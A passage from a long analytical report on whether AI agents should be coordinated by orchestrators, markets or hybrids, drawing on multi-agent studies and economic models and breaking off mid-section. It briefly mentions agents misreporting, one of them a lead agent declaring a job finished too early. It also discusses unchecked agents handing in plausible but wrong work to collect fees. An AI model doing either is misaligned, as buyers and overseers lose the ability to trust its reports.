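All four arguments rely on an orchestrator, which can fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, warns that a central orchestrator may limit how far a system can grow and may become a single point of failure. If the orchestrator in the example wrongly dismisses the patent suit as minor, it won't tell the other subagents. Even if each subagent did its part well, the report would still miss the most important fact about the company.

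In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four systems with GPT-4o as orchestrator and GPT-4 and GPT-4o as workers, and classified the failures by hand. On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of the failures. The share was highest, at 79%, in a system that retrieved information from several sources, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

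These figures probably overstate the orchestrator's share of the blame, because it also has to handle the workers' mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured how uncertain an orchestrator's choice of the next worker was, using the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of calling worker *i*. *H* is zero when the choice is certain and highest when every worker is equally likely. They fitted a curve to how *H* changed over time. When they replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence, the parameter for the size of the early swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49. The curve has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover only six steps, so the exact values mean little, but the drop suggests that unreliable workers cause much of the orchestrator's uncertainty.

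A model that reasons more is not necessarily a better orchestrator. In the same study, GPT-5 got 25.1% of steps right on a high reasoning setting and 30.2% on a low one, which used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, so newer orchestrators may do better.

Training can also make orchestrators delegate poorly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes some that learn to stop delegating and others that send nearly everything to one subagent that is slightly better than the rest. The survey found no general fix for the second problem.

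Dividing work badly can waste the effort of even a large group of capable agents. Slides from UT Austin describe an Anthropic project in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. When all sixteen worked on making the Linux operating system boot, they hit the same first bug and their fixes conflicted. Adding agents helped only after each one had different files to work on.

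### Layers, checkers and single agents

Defenders of hierarchy reply that its central agent doesn't have to do everything. Cursor once had a lead agent that planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and declare the job finished too early. Cursor solved this by letting planners hand whole areas to subplanners, which could divide them further.

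Extra layers can duplicate work, as Cursor found when it had its agents rebuild the database program SQLite from an 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5, an older version of the system produced 54 software packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. Cursor paused it after less than two hours, when it had accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between edits. A newer version required planners to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decided the same question. It produced nine packages and fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Both versions were hierarchies, so a test of one poorly designed hierarchy is weak evidence about how others would perform.

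Another remedy is a second agent that checks the orchestrator's plan. This helps only if the checker makes different mistakes from the orchestrator, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses. A checker can also become a bottleneck. Cursor removed an agent that combined other agents' code because hundreds of them had to wait for it.

Tasks that don't divide well should go to one agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends several agents when irrelevant material clutters the context, when parts can run in parallel, or when specialization helps an agent choose tools or stay focused. It adds that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. This advice is sensible, but it limits the case for hierarchy to work that divides into parts that still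 need coordinating.

Even for dependent tasks, a central orchestrator may not be the best coordinator. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested agents that delegate tasks to one another through explicit commitments, which state what both sides are responsible for. These agents outperformed strong centralized systems and decentralized ones, by up to 18.7 points in task performance. The commitments involve no prices, but they resemble contracts more than orders.

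### What must be true for the case to hold

The case for hierarchy depends on several claims that experiments could test:

- **Plans change often, and changing them by instruction saves money.** Researchers could count how often orchestrators revise tasks midway, and compare the cost with that of amending or replacing a contract.
- **Shared context improves the work.** The same worker could do a task once from a fixed specification and once with an orchestrator that answers questions and revises the brief, on the same total budget.
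- **Seeing the process helps a checker.** Reviewers who can read a worker's steps should catch enough extra errors to justify the cost of reading them.
- **A person can intervene in time.** Researchers could plant a harmful action in one subagent's work and see whether someone watching the orchestrator notices and stops it.
- **Orchestrators are good at their job.** *SwarmBench* (2026) scores ten models on how well they split a task, delegate the parts and combine the results. High scores would weaken the bottleneck objection, provided they carry over to real work.

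The most useful experiment would run the same models twice on the same job, one that can be divided into parts, with the same total budget. In the first run the models would work under an orchestrator, and in the second they would have separate owners who bid for the parts and bear their own losses. The job should include a surprise like the patent suit, because a job that goes exactly to plan would test almost none of the advantages claimed for hierarchy.

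## The case for markets

Supporters of markets doubt that the orchestrator knows enough to give each task to the right agent, as the case for hierarchy assumes. They think much of the relevant knowledge is scattered among the agents and their owners, who can use it without explaining it to anyone, by choosing which jobs to bid for and at what price.

### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek made this argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If one mind had all the relevant facts, planning an economy would be a problem of pure logic, but no mind has them. A committee of experts might collect the best scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change from day to day and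 disappear when a planning office lumps unlike things together in its statistics. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision.

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices usually supply it. When tin becomes scarce, manufacturers see its price rise and use less of it, and makers of substitutes find that they can sell more. Few of them need to know whether the cause is a closed mine or a new use for tin.

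Something similar could happen with the company report. The owner of an outside agent may have indexed the relevant court's records last week for another client, and so could do the lawsuits part for a fraction of the usual cost. The buying firm's orchestrator would not ask about this, and the owner might not be free to discuss the other client. If the job is open to bids, the owner can simply offer a low price.

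A buyer can test the few leading models and still not fully know how an agent will perform. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a study of whether AI agents are ready to bid for work, gives two reasons. Even someone who knows a model well can't fully predict whether it will manage a particular task or how many tokens it will use, and an outside buyer can't inspect the tools, software and information that an agent's operator has added to the model. The second reason is stronger, because the first doesn't show that the agent itself can predict whether it will succeed.

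Krishnan (2026), in *Why Coase needs Hayek*, concedes that copies of a model start out much the same. They become less alike as they work from different instructions, notes and records, and Krishnan expects markets to become necessary once models learn continually from their own work. If so, Hayek's argument applies only weakly to new copies of one model and more strongly to agents with long, separate histories.

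### Early markets in computing

Computer scientists borrowed the idea of contracting long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers in a network could share out tasks by announcing them, bidding and awarding contracts, much as ERC-8183 does now. In a simulated example, processors had to map vehicle traffic using scattered sensors. A processor announced that it needed data from a certain area. Each sensor identified the nearest processor and sent it a bid, and the processor chose a set of bidders that covered its area with a suitable mix of equipment. A computer that won a task could also split it up and manage contractors of its own.

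The bids in Smith's protocol contained no prices. A sensor's bid listed only its position and equipment, and misstating them would have brought no advantage, because all the computers were working on the same problem. So the protocol shows that bidding can spread decisions across a network, but it is not a market in the economic sense. Smith thought it best suited to problems that break into fairly independent parts.

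*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) explains what prices add with an example of two programs and two machines. A theorem prover has high priority, and a simulation of fluid flow has low priority. Both would run better on the faster machine, which has special hardware that the simulation badly needs and the theorem prover hardly uses. A scheduler that follows priorities gives the fast machine to the theorem prover. If the programs had to pay, the simulation would offer almost nothing for the slow machine, leaving it cheap enough that the theorem prover would take it. Suppose, for illustration, that the theorem prover's work is worth 10 on the fast machine and 9 on the slow one, and the simulation's is worth 8 and 1. Following priorities yields a total of 11, and swapping the machines yields 17.

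Miller and Drexler wanted whole software systems to work as markets. Owners of machines would charge programs for storage and processing time, each program would pass its costs on to whatever it served, and the final user would pay for everything. Like Hayek, they argued that knowledge of priorities was spread among thousands of programmers, so fixed rules in an operating system would waste resources. But they accepted Coase's point that using prices is costly. For small transactions, the accounting and negotiation would cost more than they saved, so programs would group into "firms", leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They thought nobody had built such a system yet partly because existing software systems were too small to need it. This is plausible, but it means that small experiments can't settle the argument.

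In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, Wellman (1993) built a small artificial economy in which two shippers each had to send 10 units of cargo across a network of four locations. Both could use one shared link. Moving *x* units over that link cost 2*x*² + 5*x*, so the cost per unit rose with traffic. At first the shippers split the cost of each link in proportion to their use. They sent a total of 5.72 units over the shared link and paid about 16 per unit, although the marginal cost (the rate at which extra cargo raised the total cost) was about 28 per unit. They therefore overused the link, and their total cost was 1,143. Wellman then gave each link an owner that charged the marginal cost. The shippers moved some cargo to other links, and the total fell to 1,136, the lowest possible, without a central planner.

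That saves only 0.6%. The link owners also made a profit of 378, which raised the shippers' bill to 1,514, and the shippers came out ahead only because Wellman returned the profit to them. The proof that prices will settle also assumes that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. The parts of a company report violate this assumption, because a firm that can't afford the technology part may have little use for the lawsuits part.

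Knowledge Problem, a newsletter, describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which universal use of AI agents congested a market and cut welfare by 88%. Prices restored most of the gains, but the agents did not come up with prices themselves.

### A model with two agents

Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to show how private knowledge can make a market valuable. A buyer gains *v* if an agent completes a task, which a strong agent and a cheaper one could each attempt. Each agent's fit with the task is its general ability plus a random amount specific to that task, and the agent succeeds if its fit is at least as high as the task's difficulty. The buyer knows only how often each agent succeeds on tasks of that difficulty. Each agent also observes its own random amount before bidding, so it knows whether it would succeed.

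The buyer pays only for success. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability π, an agent that bids *b* expects to earn π*b* − *c*, so it breaks even at *b* = *c*/π. For example, an agent that spends 3 on each attempt and succeeds three times out of four has to bid 4 to break even. In the model, π is either one or zero, because the agent knows the outcome. A capable agent bids its cost, and an incapable agent can't break even at any price, so it stays out.

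Every bid therefore comes from an agent that can do the job. The buyer takes the lowest bid, so the strong agent wins only when the cheap agent can't do the job. If neither can, nobody spends anything.

Suppose the task is worth 10. The strong agent costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.8, the cheap agent costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5, and their outcomes are independent. The table shows the value of the result minus the cost of the attempts.

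| Who can do the task | Probability | Always use the strong agent | Always use the cheap agent | Run both at once | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Only the strong agent | 0.4 | 7 | −1 | 6 | 7 |
| Only the cheap agent | 0.1 | −3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **5** | **4** | **5** | **7.3** |

The market is best or tied for best in every row. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that it never does worse than the other three rules as long as the task is worth more than either agent's cost.

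Those three rules leave out a good option, however. A hierarchy that can check results could try the cheap agent first and use the strong one only if the cheap one fails. The firm always spends 1 on the cheap agent, which succeeds half the time. In the other half, it spends 3 more for a 0.8 chance of success. The average gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 3) − 1 = 6.5. This is the report's own calculation and does not appear in *MarketBench*.

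Private knowledge is therefore worth 0.8 in this example. The market beats the best fixed rule by 2.3, but a manager could get 1.5 of that by checking the work and trying again. The remaining 0.8 is the average cost of failed attempts. The firm wastes 1 on the cheap agent in the half of cases where it fails, and another 3 on the strong agent in the one case in ten where it fails too. This cost does not depend on the value of the task. Private knowledge matters most when attempts are expensive and often fail, or when a deadline leaves no time for a second attempt.

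### Experiments with bidding agents

Researchers have begun to build bidding systems with language models. *GHIssueMarket* (2024) simulates a market in which coding agents auction software problems to one another and pay in small amounts of cryptocurrency.

Krishnan compared three ways of handling 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, one strong model worked alone. In the second, a central model split each task among three workers, had the results criticized, and then revised them. In the third, three models bid for each task, and another could try if the first answer was bad.

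| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Central model with workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

Bidding did best on reasoning, where it scored 7.1 against 5.1 and 5.2 for the others. On one probability problem, only the bidding runs found the right answer. On coding, it won one task out of five, and 4 of the 15 runs ended without any model taking the job. Krishnan attributes the success mainly to second attempts by a different model, since the models judged their own abilities badly. A manager can also pass a failed task to another model, so the result counts against managers that split up every task but not against those that check and retry. Fifteen tasks are also too few to establish much.

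*Economy of Minds*, a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute, relies more heavily on prices. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes how 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money for the right to take the next step in a task. Agents earn money when their steps help complete the task, while those that are repeatedly unhelpful lose it and may drop out. With practice, a group built on the Llama 3.1 model raised its accuracy on a set of math problems from 15.9% to 57%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent. Results generally fell when the researchers removed the auction or other market rules, which suggests that the rules contributed something beyond the number of agents. The researchers have not yet compared the group with a single model on an equal computing budget.

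Krishnan's system and Economy of Minds are both internal auctions, so they test bidding but not separate ownership.

### What separate owners add

An outside agent's owner bears the loss when a job costs more than the bid, so the owner has a reason to improve the agent and to turn down jobs it will probably fail. Miller and Drexler made the same point about programs, arguing that if each one pays for what it uses, its inefficiency harms only that program and its customers. An outside agent's owner also keeps the gain from any improvement, which Williamson thought was hard to arrange inside a firm.

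This works only through the owner, because the model has no money to lose. The owner's loss may also be much smaller than the buyer's. If an agent misses the patent suit, its owner might forfeit a fee, while the buyer might overpay for a company.

Separate ownership also makes it easier for new suppliers to enter. In Smith's network, a new computer could start by listening to announcements and sending bids, whereas under direct assignment somebody would first have to connect it to the others. Similarly, an orchestrator can only call on agents that its operator has set up, which is a handicap when better models appear every few months. *Agentic Enterprise* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) calls for the platforms that supply agents to businesses to have low barriers to entry and exit, and to offer a range of qualities and prices.

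Buyers have little reason to trust a newcomer. Miller and Drexler pointed out that warnings about bad sellers are useless if a seller can easily return under a new name. They expected buyers to look for sellers with a good record instead, and suggested that a newcomer could post a bond and lose it if its work was poor. Both sides then need to trust a third party to hold the money and judge the work.

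The last advantage of a market is that it doesn't depend on a single planner. Smith designed the protocol so that no computer's failure could completely block the bidding. If a contractor failed, its manager could notice and announce the task again. Orchestrators cause many failures, and a market limits their effects more when it has many buyers, because one buyer's bad plan need not affect the others. It helps little within one job, where the buyer still depends on its own orchestrator to plan the report.

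A market can fail as a whole. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse by reacting to one another. A market of AI agents closely linked to the human economy could spread similar damage.

### When a market works

A market needs bids that contain information the buyer lacks. Suppose the two agents in the model know only their average success rates, which the buyer also knows. The cheap agent has to ask for 1/0.5 = 2 and the strong one for 3/0.8 = 3.75. If the lowest bid wins and there is no second attempt, the buyer expects to gain 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4, less than the 5 it would get by always using the strong agent. (This calculation and the next are also the author's.) The buyer could adjust each bid for the bidder's record, but it would then be relying on its own knowledge, as an orchestrator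 does.

Agents don't need perfect foresight to make useful bids. Fradkin and Krishnan note that a bid can help if it reflects anything about the task that the buyer doesn't already know, though the models they tested forecast their own success and costs poorly. People often don't know their own chances of success or costs either, as Krishnan observes in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, and human markets then rely on reputation and liability.

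A market also needs enough competing agents. The model assumes that agents bid just enough to break even, so the buyer gets the whole 7.3. Suppose instead that the winner receives the next-lowest bid, which is a common auction rule, or 10 if nobody else bids. When both agents are capable, the cheap one wins and receives 3, which leaves the buyer 7. When only one is capable, it receives 10 and the buyer gains nothing.

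The buyer's average gain is then 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, and the sellers keep the other 4.5. The market still produces the most total value, but the buyer would gain 5 by running the strong agent itself. The buyer could also raise its market gain to 6.3 by refusing to pay more than 3, but choosing that limit requires knowing the sellers' costs. Additional capable bidders would also push the price down, though Williamson warned that a contract that attracts many rivals at first may have few left once the winner has learned the job.

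Finally, somebody must be able to check the results, because the buyer pays only for success. The coding tasks in *MarketBench* come with tests that a correct fix must pass. Without such a check, an incapable agent can bid low, hand in something plausible and collect the fee, and honest suppliers will struggle to match its price. The lawsuits part of the company report is harder to check than code. The firm can look up every case that a provider lists, but it would have to repeat much of the search to find any that the provider missed.

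## The case for combining the two

People who favour combinations accept much of the case for both hierarchy and markets, but think each case holds only for some subtasks. A firm that has an orchestrator and can also hire outside agents could keep in-house the parts of the company report that depend on one another, and buy the parts that an outsider could do from a written description.

### Choosing subtask by subtask

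*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), a paper on business software, applies the hybrid idea within a single activity, where a firm directs some elements and buys others. Companies already do this with legal work, which their legal departments divide among in-house lawyers, cheaper outside providers and premium law firms (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, 2026).

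Their model gives a rule for each recurring category of work. Doing the work in-house costs a fixed amount *F* per year plus *c* per job, and an outside supplier charges *p* per job. If *p* is higher than *c*, the firm should do the work itself once it needs at least *q** jobs a year, where

*q** = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

If keeping an index of court records up to date costs 6,000 a year, each search costs another 20, and a supplier charges 50 per search, the threshold is 200 searches a year. A company that looks at 40 possible purchases a year should buy its searches, while an investment fund that looks at 300 should run its own. Either might still analyse financial filings in-house, because that category has its own threshold. The formula assumes that inside and outside work are equally good, so in practice *p* should include the cost of checking what the supplier delivers.

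The right model also depends on the task. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on four sizes of Qwen3, on tasks that take people between a few seconds and an hour. On the easiest coding tasks, the smallest agent succeeded 92% as often as the largest, at about a seventh of the price per token. On the hardest, it succeeded only 17% as often. A firm that uses only the largest model therefore overpays for easy work, but it can't rely on the smallest for hard work.

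*Virtual Agent Economies* takes a similar view of whole economies, in which markets and central oversight can operate at different scales of coordination.

Choosing separately for each subtask makes sense only if the subtasks are independent. *Agora*, a system by Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), auctions the steps of a reasoning problem among models. Before the auction, it merges steps that share inputs and outputs or control one another into a single lot. By the same logic, the firm should not split two parts of the report between suppliers if changes to one keep requiring changes to the other.

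### Auctions that score reliability as well as price

In a scoring auction, the buyer weighs price against a judgement of quality. The judgement can come from a central record of how well agents have done before. Agora's auction has five steps:

1. A planner splits the problem into units.
2. Each eligible agent states, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that it can do a given unit.
3. The system corrects that figure, using data on how often such claims proved right on similar tasks.
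4. It subtracts a penalty for cost and slowness, and the highest score wins.
5. If there is a reliable test of the answer, the system uses the result to improve its corrections.

The score is *p*^*γ* − *βC*, where *p* is the corrected chance of success, *C* is a cost between 0 and 1, and *β* is the weight given to cost. The exponent *γ* is at most 1, and lower values shrink the differences between high chances of success.

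Suppose *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5. One agent claims a 0.95 chance of success, but its past results support only 0.70. With a cost of 0.2, it scores 0.60. Another agent claims 0.80, and its past results support 0.78. With a cost of 0.3, it scores 0.63 and wins, even though it costs more and claims a lower chance of success.

The operator can adjust this trade-off by changing *β*. On a set of visual math problems, raising *β* from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1%. Without the corrections, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of five tests.

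In the system Alazraki and colleagues propose, each agent submits a short plan instead of a confidence estimate. All the agents, including the plan's author, score it from 0 to 5. The system estimates the plan's value from these scores and a statistical measure of how predictable its wording is. It estimates the plan's cost from its length and the model's price. The plan whose cost minus value is lowest wins provisionally. Agents cheaper than the winner then see winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and may submit a better plan.

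Compared with the largest agent alone, this auction raised the success rate from 63.8% to 67.3% on search tasks and from 58.4% to 61.1% on coding. It also lowered the average price per million tokens by 42% on search and 25% on coding. More than half of the gain in accuracy remained when agents could not see past plans. Running the auction took less than 1% of the computing.

Both systems are internal auctions in which the operator calculates the costs, so no bidder names a price. *IEMAS* (2026) describes something closer to a market. Clients bid for service, agents ask for a price, and a platform matches them after predicting each agent's cost, delay and quality. In *DRF* (2025), the agents create the record themselves by rating one another's work every round. Ratings from agents with good reputations count for more, and tasks go first to agents that combine a high reputation with a low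 cost.

### Comparing an outside offer with the cost of doing it in-house

A scoring auction chooses among workers, but the firm may first need to decide whether to hire anyone. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, propose a rule that an agent can apply to each subtask by comparing two sums:

- **Own cost** = computing + memory + energy + opportunity cost + depreciation
- **Outside cost** = price + communication + checking + integration + risk + delay

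Opportunity cost is what the same machine could have earned on other waiting work. Risk is the value of the task, *V*, multiplied by the chance that at least one of three things goes wrong, namely failure, a security breach or poor quality:

Risk = *V* × [1 − (1 − *P*_failure)(1 − *P*_security)(1 − *P*_quality)]

Suppose the lawsuits part is worth 200 to the firm, and the three chances are 5%, 1% and 10%. The risk is then about 31. If a supplier asks for 20 and the other outside costs are 12, buying costs 63 in total. If the firm's own agent would cost 45, the firm should keep the work under the rule, even though the supplier's price is less than half the agent's cost.

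This comparison favors the firm's own agent because the formula for own cost leaves out failure. If that agent also had a 10% chance of doing poor work, its cost would rise by 20 to 65, and the firm should buy. Any firm that uses the rule should also count the expected cost of its own agents' mistakes.

Before buying, the agent screens suppliers for the right skills and ranks them by cost, reliability, speed and security. The agent keeps the work if the best supplier scores too low or if it isn't confident enough in the choice. About one time in ten, it skips the screening and picks a supplier at random to learn about suppliers it would otherwise never try.

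The rule cut costs by an average of 41.8% in 239 simulated runs. Bhatt and colleagues report a saving of 20.3% in a test of 240 tasks with real models (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and 1.9% in a smaller test of 35 tasks without random picks. They conclude that agents have to explore the market, because an agent that knows nothing about suppliers will keep everything in-house.

The prices suggest a simpler explanation, which is that on price alone, buying could only have raised the bill. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while suppliers charged between $0.80 and $2.00, at least 40,000 times as much. The agent outsourced 11.4% of the 240 tasks, the same share it assigned at random, so apparently the rule itself never led it to buy. Bhatt and colleagues also report savings of up to 344.4% on single tasks, which would mean that those tasks had a negative cost. They confirmed only 28 calls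 to the outside models.

So the 20.3% figure is not good evidence that the rule saves money. The list of costs is still useful, particularly because it includes costs that a price leaves out.

### Markets with an overseer

In a bounded market, agents trade freely within rules and limits that somebody else sets. The fullest proposal is the "sandbox economy" in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues, who classify such economies by origin and by permeability (how easily events inside affect the human economy and the reverse), think a completely sealed market would be useless, since people need to get something out of it. They therefore want a designed market with controlled openings. It would work roughly as follows:

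- **Admission.** Agents carry signed digital certificates, for example from a marketplace confirming that they completed earlier jobs. A buyer can verify the signature and then decide whether to trust whoever issued it.
- **Money.** Agents may trade in a separate currency. Limits on exchanging it for ordinary money would help stop a crash inside from spreading.
- **Supervision.** Automated overseers watch the trading, enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. A second automated layer can freeze accounts or transactions while it gathers evidence.
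- **Appeal to people.** Human experts decide only the cases that are unusually complex, new or serious, using records that nobody can alter.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles. They also warn that no single actor controls permeability. A firm can limit its own agents' spending, but a crash could still reach it if its competitors let their agents trade without limits.

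*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) also proposes dividing authority among three bodies. One sets the rules, another does the work, and a third checks the result before releasing it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes a platform and a crypto token built on this design, and the paper's main example is a design exercise. Neither proposal includes a trial of the complete market, so there is less evidence for them than for scoring auctions.

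### Which parts of the company report to buy

For a firm that considers a few dozen purchases a year, a sensible division might look like this:

| Part | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | Keep | The findings often change what the other parts should look for |
| Lawsuits | Buy the search of court records | A supplier with an index can search more cheaply, and the firm can look up every case it lists |
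| Customers | Keep | A careless question to a customer could reveal the planned purchase |
| Technology | Buy the patent search, keep the assessment | Patent records are public, but the value of the technology depends on why the firm wants the company |
| Write-up | Keep | It depends on everything else |

Two of the five parts are too large for a single choice between hierarchy and market. Finding the lawsuits can be done as a separate job, but judging whether they should stop the deal can't.

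The firm could invite bids for both searches from a list of approved suppliers, set a spending limit, and forbid any contact with the company under review. It could also ask for searches on three companies, two of them decoys whose lawsuits and patents it already knows. The decoys would make the real target harder to guess, and the firm could count the cases or patents each supplier missed and record the results for the next auction. The extra searches cost money, so they make sense only when secrecy or completeness matters enough.

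If the supplier then finds the patent suit, the orchestrator can still redirect the firm's own subagents and may need to buy only one more patent search.

### Whether a combination inherits both sets of problems

Critics can reply that the firm now has two systems to run and that neither works as well as it would alone. One problem is that it becomes unclear who has authority. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that comparing transaction costs does not settle who can defend a result when different parties do the work, coordinate it and use it. Suppose the supplier misses the patent suit because the court listed it under a subsidiary's name. Each party did roughly what it was supposed to do. The supplier followed the description, the orchestrator wrote it from the filings subagent's findings, and the checker approved the result.

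The checker can also become a bottleneck, just as an orchestrator can. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a marketplace as decentralized even though an orchestrator posts the tasks.

A scoring auction also depends on a central record, which may not fit the work. On scientific coding, Agora beat the best single model by only 0.2 percentage points, and Zhou and colleagues suggest the gain was small because they had built its corrections on competitive programming problems. The plan auction depended on its largest agent. When agents could not see past plans, the largest one contributed most to the results at every level of difficulty, even where it did not do most of the tasks, partly because it helped judge the plans. An operator that dropped it to save money would also lose its best judge.

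Defenders can answer the first problem by settling who decides what in each subtask before work starts. The firm decides what to buy and whether to accept it, and the supplier decides how to do the work. This would not have found the missing suit, but it makes the firm responsible for writing an adequate description.

On bottlenecks, they can point out that judging work may take far less effort than doing it, as it did in the plan auction, and that tiered supervision sends only a few cases to people. This addresses overload well, but it addresses error less well. An incomplete list of lawsuits looks like any other list, so the automated overseers would have no reason to pass it on to a person. To catch that kind of mistake, the firm needs tests with known answers, like the decoy companies.

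The objection about cost is harder to answer. A combination needs an orchestrator as well as contracts, supplier records and a checker. On Williamson's cost curves, a hybrid might not be the cheapest form at any point. A firm that buys one company every ten years would probably spend more on setting this up than it could save on two searches. It could use a platform that keeps records for many buyers, but it would then depend on a central party it does not control.

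## Whether AI agents lower the costs of markets or of hierarchies more

A firm chooses between a market, a hierarchy and a hybrid by comparing their costs, which AI agents are now changing. Like the telephone in Coase's example, agents may lower the costs of both buying and managing, so the boundary of the firm moves only if one cost falls more than the other.

The search of court records shows how easily the savings can cancel out. At the costs assumed earlier, a firm should run its own searches if it needs at least 200 a year. What AI does to that threshold depends on whose costs it halves:

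| What AI halves | Yearly cost of the index | Own cost per search | Supplier's price | Searches a year at which making pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Only the firm's own costs | 3,000 | 10 | 50 | 75 |
| Only the supplier's price | 6,000 | 20 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Everything | 3,000 | 10 | 25 | 200 |

Zhang and colleagues, whose formula gives these thresholds, conclude that AI's net effect on the make-or-buy decision is ambiguous. Anyone who predicts that AI will shrink or enlarge firms has to explain why it will lower the costs of markets more than those of hierarchies, or the reverse.

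### Cheaper bargaining or bigger firms

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once. Because its time costs little, it can also bargain for longer than a person would. It might start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. The paper predicts only that the boundary between what firms make and what they buy will shift significantly, and doesn't say in which direction. Cheaper quotes and bargaining seem to favor buying, but monitoring is as useful to a manager as to a buyer.

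Easier bargaining can also create new problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive more applications than they can screen well. A firm that invites bids for the lawsuits part might have the same trouble. Sellers may also respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the Internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen.

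In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons to expect larger firms instead. They argue that the obstacles to a firm's growth seem to come from human limitations. People communicate slowly and most dislike work, so a growing firm must spend more on coordination and supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to build them not to shirk.

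Agents may also give large firms new advantages. As they work, they produce data that can improve them, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents. If one agent learns that a court sometimes lists companies under a subsidiary's name, all the firm's copies could use this the same day, while agents with other owners would have to discover it or buy the information. Agents may also carry skills from one industry to another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which it becomes cheaper for one firm to hold many different capabilities, while separate markets come to need similar ones. In this model, the economy then switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones operating across industries.

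This is a better argument for large firms than for hierarchies. The company with the most data may well be a supplier, since one that searches court records for 300 clients sees far more cases than any single client does. Its clients would then have more reason to buy from it. Copying could therefore concentrate an industry among a few large sellers without leading clients to do in-house any of the work they now buy.

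### The headless firm

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict an hourglass-shaped structure. At the top, an interface turns what a user wants into tasks. In the narrow middle, shared technical standards connect that interface to providers. At the bottom, many specialized agents compete for the work. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems.

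Their model starts with the cost of connecting agents. If each of *n* agents connects directly to every other, the system has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, or 1,225 for 50 agents. If each agent instead connects once to a shared standard, 50 agents need only 50 connections. Adding another agent then takes one new connection instead of 50.

Somebody also has to check the work. For a task that involves *k* agents, the cost of checking is

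*b* × *k*^*γ* + *d* × *q* × *k*²

The first term is the cost of checking each agent's work separately. If checkers can reuse the same tests, *γ* is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of agents. The second term is the cost of checking that the agents' results fit together, where *q* is the share of agents whose results depend on one another. The constants *b* and *d* scale the costs of the two kinds of check.

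Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and *γ* is 0.5. If the agents' results are independent (*q* = 0), going from 4 agents to 16 raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4. If *q* is 0.1, the cost rises from 3.6 to 29.6. Klein and Wieczorek warn that their structure loses its advantage if *q* grows with the number of providers, but in this example even a small, constant *q* makes tasks with many agents expensive. They exclude tightly coupled work such as core financial ledgers, and acknowledge that they assumed *γ* is below 1 without deriving it.

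The model also doesn't explain why the agents would have separate owners. A firm could connect 50 agents of its own through the same standard and save just as much. Klein and Wieczorek instead base their case for separate ownership on how fast knowledge goes out of date. In medicine, law or software, a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, while a firm that does the work itself bears all of it. They therefore expect firms to break up in fast-moving fields but to grow in stable ones, such as logistics and manufacturing, because AI also makes supervision cheaper. This is plausible, but the argument would weaken if agents could keep up with new rules by themselves at little cost. Klein and Wieczorek have not tested it against data on firm sizes.

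### Coding agents and in-house software

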